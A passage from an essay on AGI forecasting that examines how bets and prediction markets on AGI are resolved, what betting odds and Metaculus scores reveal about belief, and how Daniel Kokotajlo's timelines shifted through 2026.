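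Under the author's unusual definition, OpenAI would "hint" at AGI by doing something that its rules reserved for AGI, such as withholding a system from Microsoft, whose licence covered only pre-AGI technology. The author promised not to trade because judging this part would be subjective. Traders on Manifold worried that OpenAI might invoke the clause merely to escape the contract. The author had said, in reply to a different objection, that the market was about whether OpenAI would claim AGI by its own definition, which suggests that a cynical claim could have counted.

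The question's author had relied on OpenAI's rule that its own board would determine when the company had attained AGI. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to new terms, quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A trader complained that people were now betting on a moderator's guess about what the absent author would have thought of a contract the author had never seen, and asked the moderators to explain their thinking before the deadline.

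Metaculus' question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved to no, and there was little evidence for a yes. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their definition of AGI and their process for confirming it were unchanged, which implies that OpenAI had not used the AGI clause in their contract.

The expert panel might have been useful for settling other bets, since it would have had to examine a real system with a lot of money at stake. But it lasted six months and never had a declaration to verify. In April 2026, a new agreement made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of technological progress, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

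### A medal nobody can win

In September 2021 Metaculus opened a question on when an AI would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal for passing a Turing test (*When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, 2021). Only five people answered, and their median forecast was July 2031. The contest has since ended. On 14 March 2025 Metaculus resolved the question as "ambiguous", which annuls it.

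Metaculus could have argued that the medal would never be awarded and resolved the question to a date after 2100. Forecasters had given such a date only a 0.5% chance, so they would have scored badly for failing to predict that the prize would close, when they were trying to predict progress in AI. Metaculus annulled the question instead, which avoided those bad scores but also gave no credit to anyone who had foreseen the closure.

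The question on weakly general AI avoided the same outcome because it accepts a test of the same kind as the Loebner Prize's. But such a test may never take place. When Reeves suggested improving the Turing test by having people pretend to be machines, Primer replied that "there's no way such a test will actually be performed". Many questions on AGI have this problem because question writers make the test harder so that nobody can dispute a pass, and the harder test costs more to run. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* attracted 791 forecasters. By December 2024 it had closed to new forecasts but still had no ruling.

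### An image bet won twice

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI would soon be able to draw complicated scenes correctly. Image generators could already produce all the objects in a request but often got the relationships between them wrong. Vitor thought fixing this might require human-level AI.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's bet. On 1 June 2025, the bettors would enter five descriptions, such as "a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick", into the best image generator and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if at least three of the five descriptions produced an image that was correct "in every particular". If the bettors disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

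Alexander declared victory in September 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three of the five prompts. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran a company that evaluates AI output, asked his team to mark the images. They passed only the cat in a top hat. The bell on a llama's tail looked like a globe, and a ball that should have been red was closer to orange. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

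Chen's team graded newer images in January 2024 and passed two scenes out of five. Traders on prediction markets had put a 62% chance on Chen declaring Alexander the winner by the end of 2023, and some were furious. By then, many onlookers had lost track of who was judging the bet. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, written about six months before the deadline, called Chen the official judge and "a very strict grader", although the terms named Gwern. Alexander later thought that images from that December deserved three out of five, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm it, so he waited.

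On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT's 4o model got all five scenes right, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Gwern was still willing to interpret the ball's colour generously, because the whole picture had a yellow tint. The fixed test date helped Vitor in 2022, when the evidence was weak, and Alexander in 2025, when the images left little to argue about.

The result did not settle the wider disagreement. Alexander had introduced the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality", the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the specific terms but disputed the broader conclusion. Marcus had a point, since five short descriptions can't cover everything a person might ask for, and Alexander himself showed that 4o failed on a longer one. But Vitor had accepted those five as a fair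 test, so Alexander still won the bet despite the later failure.

### Why better wording doesn't end the disputes

Nobody can anticipate every event that might test a definition. In January 2026 the US captured Venezuela's president and announced that it would run the country. Polymarket had defined an invasion as an offensive meant to establish control over territory. It decided that the US action did not qualify, which disappointed traders who thought the answer was obvious.

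AGI is harder to define because people's idea of it changes as AI improves. Reeves wrote that people once thought grandmaster-level chess would require AGI, and that he had thought the same about explaining jokes and solving difficult mathematics problems. Precise tests can therefore stop being good evidence of AGI by the deadline. Using general wording instead leaves the hard decision about what counts to whoever resolves the question, perhaps years later.

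Even people who judge only their own forecasts can have trouble deciding whether they were right. In *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster decided that AI had disproved a prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, then checked and found the case "more ambiguous" than it had seemed.

### When informed judges disagree

Good judges with all the evidence may still reach opposite answers. In a February 2026 *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that, by "reasonable standards", current AI is already generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). The four are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist.

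The argument that Johnson summarises for the University of California uses three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. On this view, leading models have reached the first two levels, and AGI does not require the third because most people would fail it.

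This is a strong argument against requiring an AI to be better than almost everyone, but a weaker one for the claim that AI can replace people at work, because someone can solve olympiad problems and still be a bad employee. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical reply, accepts that AI can do many of the clever things people do, but objects that the commentary moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they meant the same thing.

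A judge persuaded by Chen and colleagues' commentary could say that AGI exists but rule against Brundage, because he needs at least one achievement from its third level to win. Under Reeves's test, the same judge would have to decide whether employers prefer AI to people. Marcus could accept every test result in the commentary and still say that AGI hasn't arrived. A trader posted the commentary on Manifold's market for AGI before 2027 as an argument for yes, but the market's probability was still only 3%.

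Such a split would matter most on a three-member panel with one member from each side. If the two partisans vote as expected, the third decides alone, so the panel is no better than a single judge. The Kapor–Kurzweil committee has this structure, although its members only design the test and choose the judges who vote.

### Remedies and their costs

Naming the judge in advance prevents arguments about who decides, as long as that person remains available. A backup judge is useful even when the event is clear. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve to yes if either of two named people acknowledged an AI's success. Manifold took over the market and resolved it on 9 December, almost five months after two companies announced gold-medal scores.

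Disclosure is a simpler remedy. Another Manifold user proposed a red warning sign beside any market whose author had a position in it. This would let cautious traders stay away, but it would not make a biased ruling fairer. Banning authors from trading would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also drive some authors away, since many of them create markets in order to bet. A ban wouldn't help if the author disappeared, as the OpenAI market shows.

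Detailed rules for borderline cases can settle likely disputes in advance, but they also narrow the question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has been achieved* excludes casual remarks, officials speaking for themselves and declarations of "superintelligence" that do not mention AGI. A French official's statement that the US had achieved AGI wouldn't count either. A government could describe a system that amounts to AGI, and the question would still resolve "no" if the government used a different term.

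Other market creators use someone else's definition of AGI. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released* uses the scoring system from *A Definition of AGI*, under which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%. The paper requires 100% for AGI, but the market's creator set the threshold at above 95%. One of the listed events was OpenAI declaring AGI under its agreement with Microsoft, which became impossible when the relevant clause ended.

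Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI* relies on its users, who are supposed to vote at the start of each year on whether AGI existed in the previous one. The meaning of AGI can then change with public opinion, but the poll measures what Manifold's users call AGI, and someone has to hold it. A trader had to ask for the 2024 poll because the question's author was on a break, and the options for 2024 and 2025 were both still open in April 2026.

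A Manifold market on whether people will talk less about AGI relies on the personal judgment of a Forbes columnist. The market's author is therefore free to trade in it, but the columnist doesn't have to explain the ruling to traders. Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* has an AI search the web, clarify the rules and resolve the market. Unlike a person, an AI won't delete its account or lose interest, and it can work through far more unlikely cases. But the market asks whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or Google DeepMind will announce AGI, so if one of those companies made the AI, the AI could have to rule on its maker's announcement.

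## What the odds and stakes reveal about belief

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so if he cared only about the money, he would need to put the chance that AI will complete eight of the ten tasks above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Marcus should accept at any estimate below that. He could think it 80% likely that he will lose and still expect to come out $2,400 ahead, so he and Brundage have good reason to warn against inferring his beliefs from the odds. The short-timeline side in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* needs much less confidence, since it breaks even at 20%.

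Since both men will donate their stakes whoever wins, the bet decides only who chooses the charity for the whole $22,000. Suppose Brundage thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 90% as much good as a dollar given to his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $2,000, and winning gains him the equivalent of $200. His break-even probability is still 91%, because both amounts are a tenth of the original stakes, but he loses less if he is overconfident. If he really put the chance at 70%, he would expect to lose the equivalent of $460, which he might accept in return for the publicity. The best evidence that Brundage is very confident is therefore the note in which he and Marcus state that he is.

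### When the winner has no use for the money

An ordinary bet pays the short-timeline side only after AGI has arrived. Money may be much less useful by then, because AI has made most things cheap or because it has killed everyone. Someone who expects either outcome needs better odds to make a bet worthwhile. If v is the value of a dollar after AGI, compared with a dollar in a world without it, the formula for the short-timeline side becomes:

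break-even probability = own stake / (own stake + v × other side's stake)

Ada, who staked $100 against Ben's $300 in the invented bet about bookkeepers, needs a 25% chance of winning to break even. If she expects money to be worth half as much after AGI, she needs a 40% chance. If she expects it to be worthless, no odds would make the bet worth taking.

A reader of the forum LessWrong suggested terms for a bet between two forecasters who put the chance of AGI before 2030 at 39% and 5%. The reader took the midpoint, 22%, so the sceptic would pay $78 if AGI came in time and the other forecaster would pay $22 if it didn't. By their own forecasts, each would expect to gain $17. But if the short-timeline forecaster expects money to lose half its value after AGI, his expected gain falls to less than $2, and if he expects it to lose more than about 56%, he should refuse the bet. That refusal would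 follow from his beliefs about AGI, so it wouldn't show that he lacked conviction.

One sceptic wrote that he would gladly accept a bet that paid him in January 2033 if nobody had created AGI by then, but he couldn't see why anyone would take the other side, since there was "only downside for them". A writer who put a 50% chance on AI passing a point of no return by 2030 said that a bet paying out after that point was worth almost nothing. This writer wanted help more than money, and proposed a trade in which people with longer timelines would act on the writer's forecast for five years, after which the writer would act on theirs.

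### Payment first

The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay at the start. As Caplan (2026) writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, "The optimist prepays the pessimist." The short-timeline side can spend the money while it is still useful, and repays a larger sum if the predicted event doesn't happen.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, made a similar bet about AGI. He received $1,000 and will repay $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no AGI in 2030. The researcher Ramana Kumar will decide in mid-2030 whether there is convincing evidence of an operational AGI. Under the guidelines, the AI should be able to solve hard, unsolved mathematics problems and withstand Marcus's style of questioning, but Kumar can change these criteria.

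The bet probably dates from 2022, since a reader who responded to it put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50% and gave a central estimate of eight years. Over eight years, the extra $100 amounts to interest of about 1.2% a year above inflation. The rate would be 1.1% if the bet started a year earlier, or 1.4% if it started a year later.

Kokotajlo is in effect risking $100 to win $1,000. These are the same 10:1 odds as in the Brundage–Marcus bet, but here they favour the short-timeline side. Before counting interest, he breaks even at a 9% chance of AGI. Anyone who can earn more than 1.2% above inflation should accept these terms even if they are certain that AGI won't arrive, so his acceptance reveals very little about his beliefs. The sceptic's acceptance reveals more, because he needs to be 91% sure of getting his money back even if he could earn nothing above inflation elsewhere, and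 98% sure if he could earn 1%. He may also have had reasons other than money.

The best-known bet of this kind is about extinction. In January 2017, Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so he could still collect even if AGI arrived in 2028.

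Doubling the money in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Caplan therefore thinks of it mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. For Yudkowsky, the break-even probability depends on r, the yearly return above inflation that he could earn on money he has now, and on the number of years T:

break-even probability = 1 − amount received × (1 + r)^T / amount owed

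In 2026 Caplan made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, who supports PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of advanced AI. Colbourn received $250 and owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. In the table, this bet has an assumed length of three and a half years.

| Recipient | Received and owed | Length | Break-even at r = 0% | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
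| Kokotajlo | $1,000, then $1,100 | 8 years | 9% | Below zero | Below zero |
| Yudkowsky | $100, then $200 | 13 years | 50% | 27% | 6% |
| Colbourn | $250, then $500 | 3.5 years | 50% | 45% | 41% |

On these figures, Colbourn's bet implies a much stronger belief than Yudkowsky's, because he has to double the money in under four years. But the calculation assumes that both men bet for the money, and Yudkowsky has said he did not. In a comment on Caplan's post, he wrote that he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his own. He asked for this bet partly as a joke, to use Caplan's winning record to prevent the end of the world. He said it did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", though he added that survival until 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for.

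### Why not just borrow?

The economist Scott Sumner asked Caplan how his bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the world ends either. This is a serious problem for the table. A doomsday bettor who can get a bank loan at a lower rate should prefer it, however likely doom is, because he escapes repaying either one if the world ends. Repaying double in under four years costs Colbourn at least 19% a year above inflation, which is more than most loans cost and more than he would lose by spending his own savings.

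Colbourn had already heard this objection to an earlier, larger bet. In 2024 a donor sent €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn promised €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. One critic estimated that Colbourn could have borrowed the €10,000 and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn answered that banks had refused him a mortgage because his income was small and irregular. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but he might lose the collateral if its price fell. His main motive was to show publicly how serious he was about the danger.

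He also put the chance of never having to repay at 50%, the break-even probability if interest is ignored. The terms fit his stated belief, but they would also fit a lower probability and a strong desire for publicity. Another critic objected that when people accept bad odds to promote a cause, bets in general become worse evidence of belief.

The donor wanted to give more to animal welfare, and Colbourn thought €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do more good than about twice as much at the end of 2027. People with such different priorities could agree to this bet even if their forecasts were quite close.

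Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. But people who do take it seriously may still not borrow massively, because few lenders will lend much more than a borrower's collateral is worth, and someone who sees a 50% chance of doom also sees a 50% chance of having to repay the debt.

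Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply a similar argument to the whole economy. If investors expected AI to transform or end the world soon, they would save less and borrow more, which would push up real interest rates. Rates were low when they wrote, so they concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of such AI within ten years. They accept that markets could be wrong, in which case believers can borrow cheaply. But an investor who bets on rising rates makes a useful profit only if rates rise before the AI arrives, and that may not happen unless many other people change their minds first.

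### Collecting the debt

A sceptic who pays first risks not being repaid. A sceptic who is 95% sure the world will survive, but only 70% sure a surviving debtor will pay, has about a 66% chance of getting the money. So does someone who trusts the debtor completely but thinks survival is only 66% likely. Both should accept or refuse the same terms, so an observer who sees only the terms can't tell the two bettors apart.

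Before he paid, Colbourn's 2024 opponent calculated that he needed to expect to receive at least 60% of the promised €20,000 to match the return on shares, which he assumed would be 5% a year above inflation. He expected to receive 90%, based on what he knew about Colbourn.

One of Caplan's readers thought the biggest uncertainty in the Yudkowsky bet was whether both men or their estates would remember it and bother to settle in 2030. The terms are meant to address this by letting Caplan's heirs collect and requiring Yudkowsky's main heir to pay if he or she inherits more than $200 from him. Another reader expected Yudkowsky's creditworthiness to depend on his views about AI. That seems right, because people who are more certain the world is about to end have less reason to keep money for a debt due afterwards.

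Collateral would solve this but defeat the purpose of paying first. If Colbourn had to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would have less to spend before 2028 than if he had never made the bet. He considered pledging his house, but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Most of these bettors therefore rely on reputation, as the parties to the growth bet do. That works better between public figures than strangers. The sceptic who wanted a bet for 2033 said lending money for seven years to a stranger in another country would amount to a gift.

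Long Bets collects both stakes at the start, so the loser can't default. The same sceptic found this slightly wasteful because the money sits for years and then goes to charity, which made the bet "largely symbolic".

Small stakes reduce the harm from a default, but they are weaker evidence of what the bettors believe. One reader mocked Caplan and Yudkowsky for signalling their sincerity on "the most weighty matters of the day" with trivial sums. Another had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligence not aligned with human values and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should have accepted only if he thought that outcome less than 1% likely. These are extreme odds, but $10 was hardly enough to justify the effort of working them out.

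### Shares that pay years later

Waiting affects share prices as well. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 5% chance that a company will announce AGI within three years, and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A No share has a 95% chance of paying $1 in three years, so today it is worth:

0.95 / 1.04³ ≈ $0.84

If Yes trades at 15 cents, No costs 85. A trader who thinks Yes is three times too expensive still has no reason to bet against it. To this trader, a Yes share is worth about 4 cents and a No share about 84, so neither is worth buying while Yes trades between 4 and 16 cents. A few enthusiasts can therefore keep the price near 15 cents even if most people who look at the market agree with the trader.

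An extreme example is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, on which Yes traded at about 3%. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* explains that pushing the price down to 1% would have meant locking up more than $1 million until the end of the year for a return of 1%. The people buying Yes may have been hoping to sell at a higher price once the No holders needed cash for other bets, rather than expecting the Second Coming. Shares in Kamala Harris winning Kentucky, a safe Republican state, had similarly risen from about 0.3 cents in late October 2024 to 1.5 cents on election day. Betting against Christ's return earned 5.5% a year, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). A price of 3% on AGI arriving by some early date may likewise be almost no evidence of what traders believe.

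Interest on open positions reduces this distortion. In December 2026 Kalshi was paying 3.5% a year on both cash and positions, though only to users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250. In April, its contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 had stood at 44%, so a "No" share cost about 56 cents. A trader who wants a return of 4% a year and receives no interest should buy "No" at that price only if they think the chance of an announcement is below about 35%. With interest at 3.5%, the threshold rises to about 43%, close to the market price, so the wait for a payout gives eligible users little reason to leave a wrong price uncorrected.

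Polymarket pays traders 4% a year, but only on selected markets. In March 2026 its list had 13, all about elections, national leaders or a ceasefire in Ukraine, and none about AGI. The lack of this payment had little effect on the price of its contract on OpenAI announcing AGI in 2026. In June, when the price was 12%, a trader who wanted a 4% annual return would have bought No unless they put the chance above about 10%. The wait for a payout can therefore explain only about two points of the price, and most of the gap between 12% and Manifold's 3% has other causes.

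### How Metaculus rewards honest forecasts

Metaculus users have no money to lock up, and the site's scoring rule gives them a reason to report what they believe. An obvious rule would be to score people by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. But someone who thought AGI had a 20% chance would then do best on average by reporting 0%, because that earns full marks 80% of the time. The rule Metaculus uses is based on a logarithm instead:

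log score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

If a forecaster believes the chance is p and reports q, the expected logarithmic score is p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is positive when q is below p, zero when they are equal, and negative when q is above p, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

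Metaculus rescales the result so that 50% on a yes-or-no question always scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. The formula is 100 × (1 + log₂ q), where q is again the probability given to the actual outcome. For a forecaster who believes AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by the deadline, the possible scores are:

| Reported chance | Score if AGI arrives | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
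|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −564 | +99 | −34 |
| 5% | −332 | +93 | +8 |
| 20% | −132 | +68 | +28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster who reports a probability below 20%, rather than 20%, gains a few points if AGI doesn't arrive but loses far more if it does. On date questions, the score depends on how much probability the forecaster put close to the actual date. Metaculus adds a small amount of probability to every date, so the worst possible score is about −230.

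Metaculus averages each person's score over the whole time a question is open, which it says encourages people to update. If a question resolves early, the remaining time is scored as zero. Without that rule, forecasters could cheat on a question such as "Will AGI arrive before 2030?" by reporting nearly 100% at first and lowering it later. If the question resolved yes early, only their high forecasts would be averaged, but if it resolved no at the deadline, those forecasts would be averaged with years of lower ones.

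The same rule makes the reward for good forecasts of general AI tiny. If it arrives in April 2030, fewer than ten of the 179 years the site's question is due to stay open will count, so a forecaster who would have scored +100 throughout will end up with about +5. Honesty is still the best strategy, but users have to wait years for that small reward.

A proper scoring rule also rewards honest forecasts only if forecasters care equally about their score in every outcome. If someone believes AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by a deadline, but would care half as much about a Metaculus score if it did, their best report is 33%. Someone who wouldn't care at all should report as close to zero as the site allows. A bet paid after AGI is unattractive for the same reason. Paying the forecaster first can't fix the problem with scores, because nobody can calculate the score until the outcome is known.

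A proper scoring rule also doesn't make people put in effort. Astral Codex Ten describes a dispute over Metaculus's older points system, which on many questions gave users points even if they were as wrong as possible. The best way to collect points was to forecast on everything, even with little thought. Metaculus has since replaced those points, but a user who wants to climb the rankings still has more to gain from a question that closes next month than from one that closes in 2199. Scoring people by trading profit wouldn't help, because it discourages forecasts on long-term questions, as *Scoring Rules* points out.

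## What each side stands to lose

Brundage will give his $20,000 to charity whether he wins or loses, so he mainly risks his reputation as a forecaster. Many people who have named a date for AGI without betting on it face the same risk.

### Deadlines and disputes

If AI can't do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage will lose on a date his critics know in advance, and they can write about it then. AI could prove Marcus wrong on any day before that, but he could dispute each result as it came in.

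In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", as Todd points out. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, but no single day settled the argument. Marcus praised the Riemann proof that followed in November and questioned how much of it the AI could have done alone.

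An unclear result also tends to help the sceptic, because the burden of proof is on whoever claims that AI met the criteria. Metaculus's question about weakly general AI has stayed open partly because nobody has made the effort to show that a system meets its Atari game requirement.

But written criteria can also hurt the sceptic, because AI may meet them before anyone would call it AGI. In January 2026, a reader of Vasco Grilo's forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* suggested that a system that clearly wasn't AGI might pass every test on Metaculus's list, which would favour people with short timelines. The reader also thought the question might be too ambiguous to ever resolve, which would favour people with long timelines.

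A sceptic who loses a bet on a technicality usually suffers more financially than in the argument about AI. If a start-up falsely announced AGI, a trader who had bet against it on Kalshi would lose the stake, but few people would think the trader had been wrong about AI. Brundage's reputation is also partly protected. If AI does seven of the ten tasks, he will owe $20,000 but still look like a better forecaster than someone who expected it to do two. The sceptic's advantage is therefore much smaller when a number or an announcement settles the bet than when judges or the public must decide what counts.

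### How much a miss should count

Suppose a believer gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by some date and a sceptic gave it 10%. Bayes' rule tells an onlooker how far to shift trust from one to the other once the date has passed:

new odds on the sceptic = old odds × (sceptic's probability for what happened / believer's probability for what happened)

The sceptic gave a 90% chance that AGI would not arrive by the deadline, and the believer gave 10%. If it doesn't arrive, an onlooker who trusted both equally should favour the sceptic nine to one, the ratio of those two probabilities. If the believer had said 75% instead, the ratio would be 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, and the onlooker's trust in the sceptic should rise only from 50% to about 55%.

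| Chance the believer gave | Shift towards a 10% sceptic if AGI doesn't arrive | Shift towards the believer if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 times | 9 times |
| 65% | 2.6 times | 6.5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 5 times |
| 35% | 1.4 times | 3.5 times |
| 25% | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |

If his odds reflect his beliefs, Brundage belongs at the top of the table because he breaks even at about 91%, while Scott Alexander belongs at the bottom because he put a 25% chance on AGI by 2027. If 2028 begins without AGI, people may well mention both men in the same article, but only Brundage would have much to explain.

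Most of a confident forecaster's loss comes near the deadline. If the believer spreads the 90% probability of AGI evenly over three years and the sceptic does the same with the 10%, the ratio in the sceptic's favour is only 1.4 after one year without AGI and 2.3 after two, but 9 after three.

A cautious forecaster can still lose a lot by repeating the same forecast. If someone gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving each year for five years, a sceptic gives it 10% each year, and it doesn't arrive, the sceptic will have assigned about 2.5 times as much probability to that outcome (0.90/0.75 = 1.2 per year, and 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5).

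This calculation shows whom to trust only if both people reported what they believed. It doesn't show that AGI is far away, let alone that it would be safe. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, Bolt (2026) used computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's failed forecast about radiology jobs to criticise AI doomerism in general. Hinton's mistake is a good reason to discount his other forecasts about jobs, but it has very little to do with whether people could control an AI more capable than themselves.

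### One forecaster's dates

Daniel Kokotajlo has left an unusually full record of changing his mind. In April 2025 his organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research, surpasses human ability in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028.

The title *AI 2027* suggested more confidence in that year than the team had. Alexander, who helped with the writing, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median forecast had already slipped to 2028 and that other team members had later dates. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested treating the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning that about four-fifths of the possibilities were slower.

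The table follows Kokotajlo's forecasts for the automation of AI companies' own work and for AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. The AGI dates up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| When he gave it | Median for AGI | Automation of AI companies' work |
|---|---|---|
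| 2018 | About 2070, inferred from another forecast | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050, inferred in the same way | |
| August 2021 | 2029 | |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | |
| April 2025, with *AI 2027* | 2028 | |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Coding: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Coding: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | | All AI research: 50% before 2029 |
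| November 2026 | Team's range: 35–65% before 2028 | All AI research: probably 2027 |

Better modelling caused much of the shift to later forecasts in 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had, mostly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Kokotajlo felt that full automation of coding couldn't be more than five years away, and he gave that feeling some weight but mostly followed the model.

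He moved back towards his intuition within months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change partly to the length of programming tasks AI could handle, which seemed to be doubling every four months instead of the five and a half he had previously estimated. He also reduced the task length he thought AI would need to handle before it could replace a company's programmers, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

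The biggest change followed a report on Anthropic by METR, which measures AI's abilities. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI itself contributed about 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put this five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

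In August, Kokotajlo gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November, an underestimate that was his most embarrassing miss of 2026. By the arithmetic above, a rival who had given it 25% would have gained on him by a factor of more than six.

METR's estimate could still be wrong. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR also cut from the public version its evidence that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the change. If the true figure is near 1.1, the new dates have much less support.

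### Learning or dodging?

Brundage's deadline stays at the end of 2027 whatever he learns, so he can't avoid being proved wrong by repeatedly postponing it. Kokotajlo can revise his forecast, but people can still judge him by his January 2025 statement that 2027 was his median year for AGI.

A forecaster's date, like the Metaculus medians, should move slightly later with each uneventful year. If it moves a full year later every year, the forecaster is probably avoiding a test. Kokotajlo's record doesn't fit that pattern. During 2025 his median moved about three and a half years later, far more than one year's passing could explain, and in 2026 it moved earlier.

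These changes of mind look sincere, but they were large, and some came late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the November update but thought many people should have updated earlier. He asked what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to contain, since AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

Other forecasters went through similar reversals. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Nikola (2024) gave a median of 2027, then added a note in February 2026 moving it to the end of 2029. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says that he recorded a video on why experts' dates had moved later, but that opinion swung back before he published it.

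The AI Futures Project also grades its own scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that by the project's own estimate, AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% as much as predicted. The overall grade mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data centres. The project pointed out in reply that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but the objection was about AI speeding up AI research, on which the whole scenario depends. METR's report, if correct, answers that objection better.

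### How the press reported the changes

In January 2026, several newspapers presented the later dates as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie wrote that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027".

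The AI Futures Project complained that articles like these compared 2027, which had been the most likely single year, with a median from a model. Some reporters had also used a version of the model with Eli Lifland's assumptions and attributed it to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a substantial delay but about half as long as the headlines implied.

The project accepted some of the blame, because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. The Independent, which the project also criticised, quoted Kokotajlo's explanation that his timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published", but this drew less attention than the year in the scenario's name.

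In November, when the dates moved earlier, the Chinese headline also described the former OpenAI researcher as changing his story. A forecaster who revises in public can expect this whether he moves his dates earlier or later. He could look more consistent by keeping a date he no longer believes, but that would be less honest.

### Offers that nobody took up

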